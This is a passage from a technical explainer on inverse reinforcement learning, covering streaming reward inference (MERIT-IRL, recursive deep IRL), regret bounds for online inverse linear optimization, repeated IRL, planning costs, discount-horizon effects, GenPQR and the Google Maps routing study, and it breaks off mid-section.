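|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT-IRL | −215 | −655 | −477 | 387 |
| Without the prior | −387 | −892 | −670 | 257 |
| Comparing only the part seen so far | −548 | −962 | −691 | 192 |
| Neither the prior nor the simulated ending | −765 | −1,349 | −1,112 | 72 |
| Learning afterwards from the whole trajectory | −209 | −648 | −456 | 390 |
| Expert | −182 | −634 | −422 | 403 |

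MERIT-IRL approached the expert's performance after 400 of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah, 600 for Walker and 500 for Hopper. For the investor, it took 140 of 252 trading days. Without the prior, it needed more than 900 steps for HalfCheetah. The versions that compared only the part of the behaviour seen so far had still not caught up after the last step.

In another simulation, a gunman crossed a building in 140 steps. After 40 steps, the learned reward did not show where he was going, but after 80 it showed his goal precisely, and the learned policy reached that goal every time.

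These results support using both the prior and the simulated ending. However, all the experts were simulated, and the test tasks lay well within the range of the training tasks. For example, the test investors had volatility thresholds between 45 and 50, while those used to train the prior ranged from 30 to 60. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works for a person unlike anyone in the training data. The scores measure how well the learned policies performed, and Liu and Zhu leave the accuracy and identifiability of the reward to future work.

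### What the regret bounds promise

With a neural-network reward, the loss may have many separate low points, and finding the lowest, which ordinary regret uses as its benchmark, can be infeasible. Liu and Zhu therefore use local regret, which measures how far the estimates are from points where the gradient is zero:

Local regret(T) = Σ ‖average gradient of L₀, …, Lₜ at θₜ‖², for t = 0 to T − 1

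They proved that its expected value grows no faster than about √T log T, which is sublinear (slower than T). The proof assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters and that the influence of the starting state fades quickly.

A small gradient means that no small change to θ would improve the fit much, but the fit may still be poor or the reward wrong. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for its reward updates and describes it as the strongest available without assuming convexity, a condition under which any local minimum is also a global one.

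For rewards that are linear in their parameters, Liu and Zhu proved a bound on ordinary regret, which grows no faster than log T.

Both bounds are weaker than they look, because each loss includes the factor γᵗ. An assistant could ignore everything it sees and always give each of two tickets a probability of one half. Its loss on each purchase would be log 2, or about 0.69, before discounting. At γ = 0.99, its total discounted loss stays below 70 however many purchases it sees, so its regret grows more slowly than log T although it has learned nothing. Its local regret also stays below a fixed limit, because the gradients shrink along with the losses. The evidence that MERIT-IRL learns comes from the experiments.

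### Why the first actions dominate

The same factor determines how much the algorithm can learn late in a deployment. At γ = 0.99, the thousandth action has a weight of about 0.00004, and the first 69 actions have half the total weight, even if the deployment never ends. If a traveller's first few weeks are unusual, years of ordinary behaviour will hardly correct the estimate.

The discount factor describes how far ahead the person plans, but the loss also uses it to set how much each observation counts. This confuses two horizons, because even if a traveller cares less about next year's trips than this year's, the choices they make next year will be just as informative about their reward function.

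The discount is needed because giving every action equal weight would stop the values of intermediate states from cancelling. When Liu and Zhu add up the discounted gradients for successive actions, each of these values appears twice with opposite signs, much as in potential shaping. Only terms for the start, the observed actions and the simulated future remain, so two simulations are enough.

The prior also keeps its influence in MERIT-IRL, whereas under Bayes' rule it matters less as evidence accumulates. The weights on all the person's actions add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, and the penalty for leaving the prior grows in proportion to their sum. Liu and Zhu proved that θ always stays within 2C/λ of the prior, where C limits how quickly the reward changes with its parameters. If the person's true parameters lie outside that range, the algorithm can't reach them, however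 many actions arrive.

An assistant that helps with many short journeys could restart the discounting at each one and carry the estimate forward. Liu and Zhu's theorems cover only a single trajectory, so this would need a separate analysis. For one continuous stream of behaviour, each update also takes more computation as the history grows. The gradient of a neural-network reward changes whenever θ changes, so the update as written has to reprocess the entire history after every action.

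### Newer streaming methods

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid storing the history. They start from maximum-entropy IRL, whose likelihood includes the logarithm of a sum over possible trajectories. That logarithm prevents an algorithm from splitting the likelihood into one term per observation, so they minimise an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood that does split. Each term compares the cost, or negative reward, of one observation with that of one simulated sample. The update is

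θ_new = θ_old − P × (gradient of observed cost − gradient of simulated cost)

The matrix P sets the size and direction of the step. P depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradients change, and the algorithm revises it after each observation, much as a Kalman filter does when tracking a moving object. At every update, the algorithm also adds another matrix, Q_θ, to P to keep the steps from shrinking to zero. With a single parameter, a constant curvature of 1 and the starting values that Ghanem and colleagues use, P would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0009 after a thousand observations without Q_θ, but stays close to 0.01 with it. Keeping the steps from shrinking also lets the estimate follow a person whose wants change, although it never fully settles.

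This behaviour requires positive curvature. If the cost function is linear in its parameters, the curvature is zero, and the same formula makes the steps grow with every observation.

Ghanem and colleagues compared the method with five others on simulated control tasks, setting the expert's score to 1 and averaging over all training episodes. It scored 0.68 on a task of driving a car out of a valley, where the next best method scored 0.25, and 0.50 on HalfCheetah, where the others scored below zero. On Hopper, it scored 0.80, about the same as the best competitor. In another simulation, a moving target inferred the goals of a radar chasing it. A radar policy based on the inferred reward scored 925, compared with 423 for the next best method.

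The averages include early episodes, so they depend on how quickly a method learns as well as how well it finally performs. In the control tasks, each learner saw the same expert trajectory of 150 to 200 steps repeatedly. The results therefore show that the method can learn quickly from a short record, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle months of new behaviour.

The size of P is another limit, because a model with d parameters needs a P with d² entries. This is manageable for the small networks in these tests, which have either two layers of 16 units or one layer of 128. For the Google Maps model, which has 360 million parameters, P would have about 130 quadrillion entries. Ghanem and colleagues suggest using established approximations for larger networks.

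Other recent work updates reward estimates over time without watching a stream of human actions. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot revises the inferred reward as it practises, but it compares its attempts with a set of task observations it was given. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks the reward of agents that are still learning, but its observer sees the successive parameter estimates in each agent's learning algorithm. An assistant watching a person would not have access to these. *SCaLE* (2026) still describes IRL as mostly offline.

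Simpler decisions allow stronger guarantees. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) studies a person who repeatedly picks the best option from a changing set, where no pick affects later choices. Its regret counts every round equally, so an assistant that ignored what it saw could not meet a sublinear bound just because later rounds counted less.

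## How much is lost while learning from repeated choices

An assistant that makes recommendations while it is still learning will get some of them wrong. Researchers have proved the tightest limits on the loss from these errors for online inverse linear optimization, where the person makes a series of unconnected choices from changing sets of options. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the assistant to a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior doctor picks, but never learns how much better that choice was.

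Each option x is a list of d numbers, one per attribute. The person has a fixed list of weights w*, which the assistant can't see, and values an option at

w* · x = w*₁x₁ + w*₂x₂ + … + w*_d x_d

In each round, the assistant recommends an option from a menu, and the person then takes the one they value most. The regret for that round is the value of the person's choice minus the value of the recommendation. By convention, w* and every option have length at most 1, so an option's value lies between −1 and 1, and the regret in a single round is at most 2.

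Suppose a traveller gives cheapness a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.6, but the assistant's current estimate swaps the two weights. The cheap ticket scores 0.6 on cheapness and 0 on speed, and the fast ticket scores 0 on cheapness and 0.6 on speed. The assistant estimates that the fast ticket is worth 0.48 to the traveller and the cheap one 0.36, so it recommends the fast one. The traveller values the cheap ticket at 0.48 and the fast one at 0.36, and buys the cheap one. The regret for this round is the difference, 0.12.

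### From choices to cuts

The assistant doesn't see the 0.12, but it can subtract the ticket it recommended from the one the traveller bought, which gives (0.6, −0.6). This difference is worth at least zero under the traveller's weights, because they bought the ticket they preferred, and at most zero under the assistant's estimate, because it recommended the ticket that looked better. So if we draw a line through the estimate at right angles to the difference, the true weights must lie on the side the difference points to, where cheapness counts for more. With three attributes the line becomes a plane, and the same argument works for any number of attributes.

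This turns the problem into a game in which a player looks for a hidden point. In each round, the player names a point p, and an opponent replies with a direction v of length 1. The hidden point must lie on the plane through p perpendicular to v, or on the side of it that v points to. The player's loss is the distance from that plane to the hidden point, which is 0.28 in the ticket example.

Two options differ by a vector of length at most 2, so the regret of a recommendation is at most twice the loss in the game. A strategy that limits the total loss to B therefore limits the total regret to 2B. The opponent picks the direction after seeing p, so this limit holds even if someone designs the menus to exploit the assistant's errors.

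### Moving the estimate

A traditional cutting-plane method keeps track of the region that all the cuts so far allow. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm keeps only a current estimate p and a matrix H, which records the directions of earlier corrections. H starts as the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Each correction then adds to H along its own direction, so the estimate takes shorter steps in directions already corrected than in new ones.

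The algorithm works as follows:

1. It recommends the best option under p. If the person takes it, nothing changes.
2. Otherwise, it finds v, the direction from the recommended option to the chosen one, scaled to length 1.
3. It moves p in the direction H⁻¹v, for a "time" α = 1/(3√d).
4. Each stretch applies only within a slab around the point where the algorithm made it. If p reaches the edge of a slab during the move, the algorithm removes that stretch from H and continues in the new direction.
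5. At the end of the move, it adds a new stretch along v. The weight of the stretch is 1/(8s²) and its slab extends 4αs² either way, where s² = v · H⁻¹v is close to 1 for an unexplored direction and close to 0 for a familiar one.

Gupta and colleagues' main addition is the removal in step 4, which they call revocation. Suppose there are 25 attributes, the hidden point is at distance 1, and every reply in the game points straight at it. The first move covers 1/15, or 0.067. Each stretch makes the next move 8/9 as long as the last, so without revocation the moves would total at most 0.6, and the player would lose at least 0.4 in every round. Revocation removes the first stretch once the estimate has moved a further 0.27, and later removes others, so the moves don't shrink toward zero.

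*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta et al., 2026) had used a similar update without revocation. Its proof tracks the distance from the estimate to the true weights, measured using H. Every stretch increases this distance, because a gap along the stretched direction counts for more. Since the increases were permanent, the method had to use small stretches, which slowed learning. Revoking a stretch reverses enough of the increase to allow much larger stretches.

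In Gupta and colleagues' proof, the squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero. Over the whole run, it falls by at least α times the total loss in the game, apart from additions that never exceed (81/8)dα². Therefore

α × total loss ≤ 1 + (81/8)dα²

With α = 1/(3√d), the right-hand side is 17/8, so the total loss is at most (51/8)√d. Doubling this gives a regret of at most 12.75√d, however long the deployment lasts.

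### Limits that stop growing

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider posed the problem in this form in 2017 and proved that the total regret over T rounds is at most of order √T. Later work lowered this bound to order d log T. Both bounds grow without limit as T increases, so the total regret may keep growing too.

Cai and colleagues explain the logarithm with a one-attribute example. Under the older updates, the squared step sizes shrink like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log T. They changed the size of the stretches so that the squared steps shrink like 1/t², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

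Their limit of order d holds for every deployment length. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) had reached the same order a month earlier, but with a much slower method. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reduced the limit to √d with a randomised method, and Gupta and colleagues achieved √d with a fast method that uses no randomness. An AI system built on Gemini 4 found their proof, and a computer proof checker verified it.

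| Method | Regret, ignoring constants | Computation per round, besides searching the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (2017) | √T | d |
| Online Newton step (2025) | d log T | d², plus a projection |
| Dewasurendra (August 2026) | d | T to a power of order d |
| Cai and colleagues (September 2026) | d | d² |
| Sakaue (September 2026) | √d on average | No polynomial limit proved |
| Gupta and colleagues (October 2026) | √d | d² log T on average |
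| Lower limit for any method | √d | – |

The d² log T figure is for a variant that skips very small stretches, which barely changes the regret. With 25 attributes and a million rounds, that is roughly 9,000 arithmetic operations per round, before constant factors. Searching a large menu for the best option could easily take longer.

With 25 attributes, Gupta and colleagues' limit on lifetime regret is 12.75 × 5, or about 64. Cai and colleagues' limit is about 520. Sakaue's proof has a constant of 2²¹, so its limit is above ten million. An assistant could not lose that much in five million rounds even if every recommendation were as bad as possible.

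A lifetime regret of 64 could come from 32 recommendations with the maximum regret of 2 each, or from 6,400 with a regret of 0.01 each. Over a million rounds, it averages 0.000064 per round.

No assistant can guarantee an expected regret below 5 over 25 or more rounds. Suppose each of the first 25 menus offers two options that differ only in one attribute, a new one each time, and the person's weight on each attribute is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2. Nothing the assistant has seen helps it choose, so it is wrong half the time. Each error adds 0.4 to the regret, so the expected regret is 0.2 per round and 5 over the 25 rounds. A better algorithm could therefore reduce regret in the worst case by at most 59, from 64 to 5.

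### Low regret without the right weights

These results limit the total regret but not when it occurs. If every train on a traveller's line has wifi, the traveller's weight for wifi never affects a choice, so the assistant can't learn it. If the railway introduces trains without wifi in the fifth year, the assistant may start making errors then. The limit of 64 still covers the whole deployment, including those errors, but it doesn't guarantee that an assistant that made few errors in the first four years will make few in the fifth.

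An assistant can recommend about as well as the person without ever identifying the weights, as Cai and colleagues point out. The theorem guarantees little about the estimated weights. The algorithm starts with every weight at zero, which is at most 1 away from the true weights, and Gupta and colleagues prove only that the estimate stays within about 1.46 of them.

An explicit estimate is still useful because someone reviewing the assistant could look up how much weight it currently gives to price. Gupta and colleagues' method provides such an estimate. It is "proper", meaning that it fixes an estimate before receiving the menu and then recommends the best option under that estimate. Dewasurendra's and Sakaue's √d methods are improper, so their recommendations may not be the best under any single set of weights.

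Guaranteeing a limit on the number of errors takes stronger assumptions than limiting the total loss they cause. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) gives a limit on the number of errors for attributes that are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as the number of changes on a journey. The weights must be non-negative and add up to one, and each menu must have a single best option.

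The linear formula can represent preferences that depend on several attributes together, because an attribute can combine others. A traveller might want a table only on long journeys, which a designer can represent by adding "table on a long journey" as an attribute. Adding one for every pair of the original 25 gives 325 attributes and raises the limit on regret from 64 to about 230. The designer still has to think of the right combinations in advance.

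### When the person chooses imperfectly

Cai and colleagues show that the proof holds even if the person does not always take the best option, as long as their choice is at least as good, by their own weights, as the assistant's recommendation. The regret then compares the recommendation with the person's actual choice. But the condition on the person's choice becomes harder to meet as the assistant improves, because when the recommendation is the best option, any worse choice by the person violates it.

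Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, removes the condition. Let D be the person's own accumulated shortfall, meaning the total value they have lost by not taking the best option each time. Measured against the person's actual choices, the assistant's regret is at most of order

√d + d^(1/4) √D

With D = 0, this is the √d limit again.

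The square root comes from a trade-off in how strongly each choice changes the assistant's estimate. If ε sets that strength, the regret is at most about √d/ε + εD. A small ε limits the effect of the person's slips but slows learning. The best ε depends on D, which is unknown, so Sakaue's algorithm runs several copies of the learner with different values of ε and mixes their estimates. New copies start at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with half the ε of the one before, so 20 are running by the millionth round.

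Suppose a person loses an average of 0.01 per round over a million rounds, so D is 10,000. With 25 attributes, the formula gives 5 + 2.24 × 100, or about 229. Sakaue doesn't give the constant that multiplies this figure. If it were 10, the assistant would fall short of the person by an average of at most 0.0023 per round, less than a quarter of the person's own shortfall.

When the assistant is compared with the best options, however, the limit on its loss also includes the person's 10,000. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the assistant will do about as well as the person, though it may do better in practice.

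Assumptions about the person's errors can justify a stronger conclusion. For the price-minded, Boltzmann-rational traveller, D would be about 270,000 over a million trips. An assistant that assumes the traveller's fast tickets were random mistakes and uses Bayes' rule would soon buy only cheap tickets and avoid almost all of that loss. Sakaue's theorem doesn't require this assumption, so it also covers systematic errors, such as always taking the top ticket on the list. In that case, however, the assistant may learn to repeat the errors.

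Sakaue also proves a result for random errors in a related problem, where an assistant estimates what each journey is worth to a traveller and learns only whether its estimate was too high or too low. If each answer is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, regardless of what happened before, the expected total error stays below a limit of order √d/κ², however many journeys there are. With 25 attributes (d = 25) and answers that are right three times in four (κ = 0.5), √d/κ² is 20. The error is measured against the true values, so in this problem the assistant overcomes the person's mistakes. But the answers must meet the same minimum reliability even when the estimate is almost right, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person's answers become close to random as two options become equally good.

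All these limits compare the assistant with one fixed set of weights. If a traveller's priorities change after a pay rise, their later choices count as errors under the old weights, and D can grow with every trip.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Similar limits hold for other kinds of reward function. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a finite list of candidate reward functions, each of which marks every possible answer as right or wrong and may mark several as right. The assistant answers and then sees one correct answer, but it doesn't find out whether its own was also correct.

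Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for which tickets a traveller finds acceptable. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the assistant recommends the ticket with the most weight behind it. After the traveller buys a ticket, the assistant updates the weights:

- Candidates that reject the purchased ticket drop to zero.
- Candidates that accept the purchased ticket but reject the recommended one double.
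- Candidates that accept both stay the same.

The total weight never rises, because the recommended ticket had at least as much support as the purchased one, so the doubling adds no more than the assistant removes from candidates that accepted only the recommended ticket. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake. It starts at 1 and can't exceed the total of 1,024, so the assistant makes at most ten mistakes. In general, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes.

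Choosing the policy that makes the observed purchases most probable can do much worse than the weighted vote. Joshi and colleagues give an example with two candidate policies, which for tickets would be "only cheap tickets are acceptable" and "all tickets are acceptable". If only cheap tickets are acceptable, the traveller always buys one, which fits both candidates. On a new route, the method that maximises probability may adopt the second candidate and buy a fast ticket instead of a cheap one. The weighted vote buys a cheap ticket because both candidates accept it. Maximising probability works well if the assistant knows roughly how the traveller chooses among acceptable tickets, as the streaming methods based on the Boltzmann formula assume.

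Joshi and colleagues' limit doesn't work for continuous weights because these give infinitely many candidates. Dewasurendra replaces them with a finite sample in which every possible reward function has a close match. A coarse sample is too imprecise to capture small losses, while a fine one contains many more candidates, and using a single level of fineness gives d log T again. Dewasurendra's algorithm therefore uses many levels and combines all their candidates in a single vote.

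The resulting theorem limits how often losses of each size can occur. With 25 linear attributes, at most 90 recommendations in the whole deployment can lose more than half the maximum, and at most 324 can lose more than about a thousandth of it.

The theorem also covers neural-network rewards, but its upper bound on total regret grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. For a network the size of the Google Maps model, the bound would exceed a billion times the largest possible loss on one recommendation, which is more than an assistant could lose on all 110 million trips in that model's data. Computation is a problem even with a few dozen parameters, because the number of candidates grows as T raised to a power of order d.

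The method is fast enough to run if only one number is unknown. Dewasurendra tested it on film ratings from the ten most active users in the MovieLens dataset. A fitted model summarised each user's taste as a direction in two dimensions, and the algorithm had to learn that direction from 256 menus of ten films. The film the user had rated highest on each menu served as their choice. The algorithm's recommendations lost 3.5 on average over all the menus, against 14.8 for the users' own choices and 7.7 for a simpler learner with an explicit estimate. The algorithm did better than the people it learned from, but the fitted model defined what counted as a loss, so if a user's ratings reflected something the model had missed, the test counted that as the user's mistake.

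### Corrections over whole tasks

Buying an annual rail pass changes which tickets are worth buying for the rest of the year, and none of the menu results allow for this. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle the effects of earlier choices on later ones by treating an entire task as one round. The reward in each task has two parts. The assistant already knows the part specific to the task, such as getting a car into a parking space. It has to learn the part that the person cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours.

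For each task, the assistant proposes a complete policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person shows the assistant the best behaviour, and this counts as one mistake. Otherwise the person does nothing.

The same geometric cuts work here because a policy's value is a weighted sum. Each weight is the reward for being in a state, and each attribute is the discounted share of time the policy spends there. A policy can therefore be treated as one option among very many. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the rewards still possible, and it plans using the reward at the centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. With 25 dimensions, each correction reduces the volume by at least 1.9%.

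Amin and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), for any sequence of tasks. Here d is one less than the number of states, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of features. With 25 features and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,500 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. That is a lot of corrections to ask of one person, although it is the worst case.

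The person also has to judge every proposal. Amin and colleagues say that a yes or no is enough, and that a poor policy the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second claim is reasonable for a clumsy parking manoeuvre but less so for harm the person can't see.

The assistant learns much faster if it can set the tasks itself. In Amin and colleagues' construction, each state offers a choice between staying there and leaving for a reference state. The assistant adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and sees which option the person prefers. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so if the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks are enough to find them all to within 0.001. Few people would let an assistant set their tasks this freely. If the assistant can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward, because the same task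 could come up every day. In that case, one correction is enough for the assistant to get the task right from then on.

Both versions require the person to demonstrate optimal behaviour and the assistant to know how actions affect the environment. The assistant must also find the best policy for its current estimate before each proposal. It can do this for a menu of tickets by comparing a few sums, but a task with many steps requires solving a full planning problem every time.

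## The cost of planning inside the inference

Scoring a candidate reward function takes only a couple of sums when a person chooses between two tickets. When actions have later consequences, the Boltzmann formula needs Q, so the system has to solve the person's planning problem separately for each candidate before it can learn from a single action.

The standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of every state and sweeps through the states, recalculating the value of each action from the current values of the states that action could lead to. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and 5 possible next states per action, one sweep takes 500,000 operations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and getting every value within 0.005 of the correct one takes about 1,000 sweeps. Scoring one candidate reward then takes 500 million operations, or half a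 second at a billion operations per second.

A system with a short, fixed list of candidates could do this once and store the results. But a streaming method that adjusts θ after every action creates a new reward, and therefore a new planning problem, each time. A thousand updates would take about eight minutes. Comparing 10,000 new candidates after every action would take more than an hour each time. Each extra feature with ten possible values also multiplies the number of states by ten, so after six such additions, scoring a single reward would take nearly six days.

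### Letting the plan lag behind the reward

A small change to the reward leaves the old values nearly right, so a system can alternate between a single sweep and a reward adjustment, as Liu and Zhu's streaming algorithm does with its single policy step per action. In the example above, this reduces each update from 500 million operations to 500,000.

Theorists justify this by treating IRL as a game. One player adjusts the reward so that the person's behaviour scores well compared with a simulated policy, and the other adjusts the policy to score better. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that min-max IRL, a common version of this game, is convex, so the search for a reward can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. Efficient algorithms can solve it if the players use learning rules with low regret. The problem of finding the reward that makes the person's actions most probable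 is not convex in general when actions have uncertain effects.

The plan is always slightly out of date. Suppose each update changes the rewards by at most 0.0001. With γ = 0.99, the correct values can then move by 0.01 per update, while a sweep is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the existing error. In the worst case, the error builds up to about 1. Smaller updates reduce this error, but they also make the estimate slower to adapt when the person's wants change.

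### Assuming that the person looks less far ahead

A shorter planning horizon also saves computation. At γ = 0.9, fewer than 100 sweeps give the same precision as 1,000 at γ = 0.99. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) found that a shorter horizon often improves the learned policy, although one would expect it to make the inferred reward worse if the person looks far ahead.

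Their explanation is overfitting. A long horizon lets the learner explain a few observations in many different ways, most of which fail in states it hasn't seen. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the learned policy is at most

[2R / (1 − γ)²] × √(log(|S| |Π| / δ) / 2N) + R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

Here γ₀ is the person's true discount factor, γ is the one the learner assumes, R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of observed actions, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term comes from limited data and grows with γ. The second comes from planning over too short a horizon and shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ₀.

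The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off, but its bound is too loose to help in choosing a horizon. With R = 1, γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90, and no policy can lose more than 100. The proof that |Π| grows with γ also requires that, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every candidate reward function. Without this restriction, any policy could be optimal for someone who never looks ahead, as Cao and colleagues' zero-value reward showed.

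The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of simulated grid world, the smallest with 100 states, and experts with γ₀ = 0.99. They tested two IRL methods and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. For both methods, the best assumed γ was below 0.99 at every amount of data. It was high when data were scarcest, because looking ahead helped the learner guess what the expert would do in unseen states. It fell at moderate amounts, where overfitting mattered most, then rose again as data increased.

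A learner can choose the horizon by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues fitted rewards at 20 discount factors to 80% of the data and kept the one that made the fewest errors on the rest. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy. But running the inference 20 times uses up much of the computation saved, and an assistant would have to repeat the choice as its data grew.

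These tests scored actions in the environment where the learning took place. A model that assumes a short planning horizon can predict those actions well and still be wrong about the reason for them. In the earlier example, a traveller buys fast tickets to earn points towards a free trip. An assistant that assumes the traveller plans only for today would conclude that they like fast trains, and would keep buying fast tickets after the points scheme ended.

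### Classification followed by regression

Searching through candidate rewards is hard because the person's best plan changes with each one, so the planning problem must be solved again every time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids this search. Its method, GenPQR, first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the person's action from the state, which gives an estimate of their policy π. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that log π is already a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly (with λ = 1). The remaining task is to pick the right reward from the feasible set.

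For this, the designer has to supply a normalisation, which fixes the average reward in each state at a known number g(s). The average uses a chosen set of action probabilities μ, which can put all the weight on a single reference action. GenPQR then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from μ

and calculates the reward as

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, ·) under μ + g(s)

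The first equation contains no maximum over actions, so it is linear. The system can solve it with a series of regressions on recorded transitions, without sweeping through every state, and does this once instead of once per candidate.

The commuter goes via the junction on 65% of days, which gives log probabilities of −0.44 for the local train and −1.04 for the direct train. If the designer fixes the direct train's reward at 5 and the onward train's at 4, then Q = −4 at the junction, where there is only one action. At the start, Q is −1.04 − 5 = −6.04 for the direct train and −0.44 − 5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −9.04 for the local train. The local train's reward is therefore −9.04 + 6.04 + 5 = 2, which is Reward A. If the designer fixes the onward train's reward at −6 instead, the same calculation gives the local train a reward of 11, which is Reward B.

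The faster method therefore requires an assumption that can't be tested against behaviour. Economists often assume that the reward for doing nothing is zero, and a medical application might use the known results of standard care. A system that will only compare policies in the same environment, with the same discount factor, can skip the second stage and use log π, because the ambiguity doesn't affect those comparisons.

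GenPQR also needs accurate probabilities for rare actions. Log π falls by 2.3 when an action is chosen once in 10,000 times instead of once in 1,000, and it takes a lot of data to distinguish those two rates. In experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that depends on one well-observed reference action, and remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

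### The Google Maps study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is the largest test of whether nested planning is computationally feasible. Each of its 200 million states is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The person's reward is a penalty that depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type. Each destination creates a separate planning problem because the best turn depends on where the driver is going.

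The team could have chosen among the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggested, which would have made the planning trivial. But the route that people actually took was often not among the five. Instead, the team reduced the cost of planning over the whole network in several ways:

- They divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and trained these in parallel.
- They compressed the road graph by merging segments that offered no choice of turn into the next segment, and by splitting junctions with many exits into simpler ones. This made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.
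- They started the maximum-entropy calculation from the value of the best route to the destination. The usual starting point contains information only about the destination itself, which has to spread outwards one segment per sweep. The better start made training 16% faster.

The paper's main new algorithm, receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP), simulates a driver in two stages. For the first H turns, the driver chooses randomly but favours better routes, which requires computationally heavy sums over many possible routes. After that, the driver follows the best route, which a standard shortest-path search finds with little computation. Setting H = 1 gives Ramachandran and Amir's model, and an unlimited H gives the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. RHIP still counts rewards after the first H turns, unlike a learner that assumes the person is short-sighted.

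H = 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy method. The team suggest that real drivers may compare nearby options carefully and estimate the rest roughly. A finite H also avoids a failure of the maximum-entropy method. When costs are close to zero, the number of long, winding routes grows faster than their probability falls, so the sum over routes becomes infinite.

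The team used two weeks of trips by people navigating with the app and held back the later trips for testing. A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. This is a strict test because the average car trip covered about 100 segments. The table shows the share of exact matches in nine test cities.

| | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
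| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| RHIP, linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Maximum entropy, flexible reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, flexible reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The flexible reward combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment, about 360 million parameters in total. Trained worldwide, it raised the share of exact matches for driving from the hand-tuned baseline's 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 16%. The 24% improvement for mopeds and scooters comes only from the test cities, because the team had no worldwide data for those vehicles.

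Most of the gain came from the flexible reward. RHIP's lead over the next best IRL method was about 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, so its benefit is mainly speed. The flexible reward also learned things that aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment, which offset the error. This improves the directions, but someone reading the reward as a description of what drivers want would wrongly conclude that they strongly prefer that segment. Some drivers may also have taken a route only because the app, which was already giving them directions, suggested it.

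Training took 1.4 GPU-years on a large cluster, or about 0.4 GPU-seconds per trip. This was possible because Google knew the road network and where each turn leads, users entered their destinations, and there were 110 million trips to learn from. Knowing the roads and the destination reduces most of the planning to finding shortest paths, which computers do very quickly. An assistant that manages someone's work would have neither a complete map of what each action leads to nor a stated goal for each day.

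The third is not available to a system that learns about one person. A commuter who makes two trips a day would need about 150,000 years to make 110 million trips. The Google team pooled trips by region, so their rewards describe what people in an area tend to prefer. They leave personalisation to future work.

### Why the whole feasible set takes too much data

Faster planning doesn't reduce the amount of behaviour a system needs to see. In problems with many states, theorists often assume linear structure: rewards and transition probabilities are both weighted sums of d known features. The amount of data an ordinary reinforcement learner needs then depends on d, not on the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that this structure is not enough for estimating the feasible reward set.

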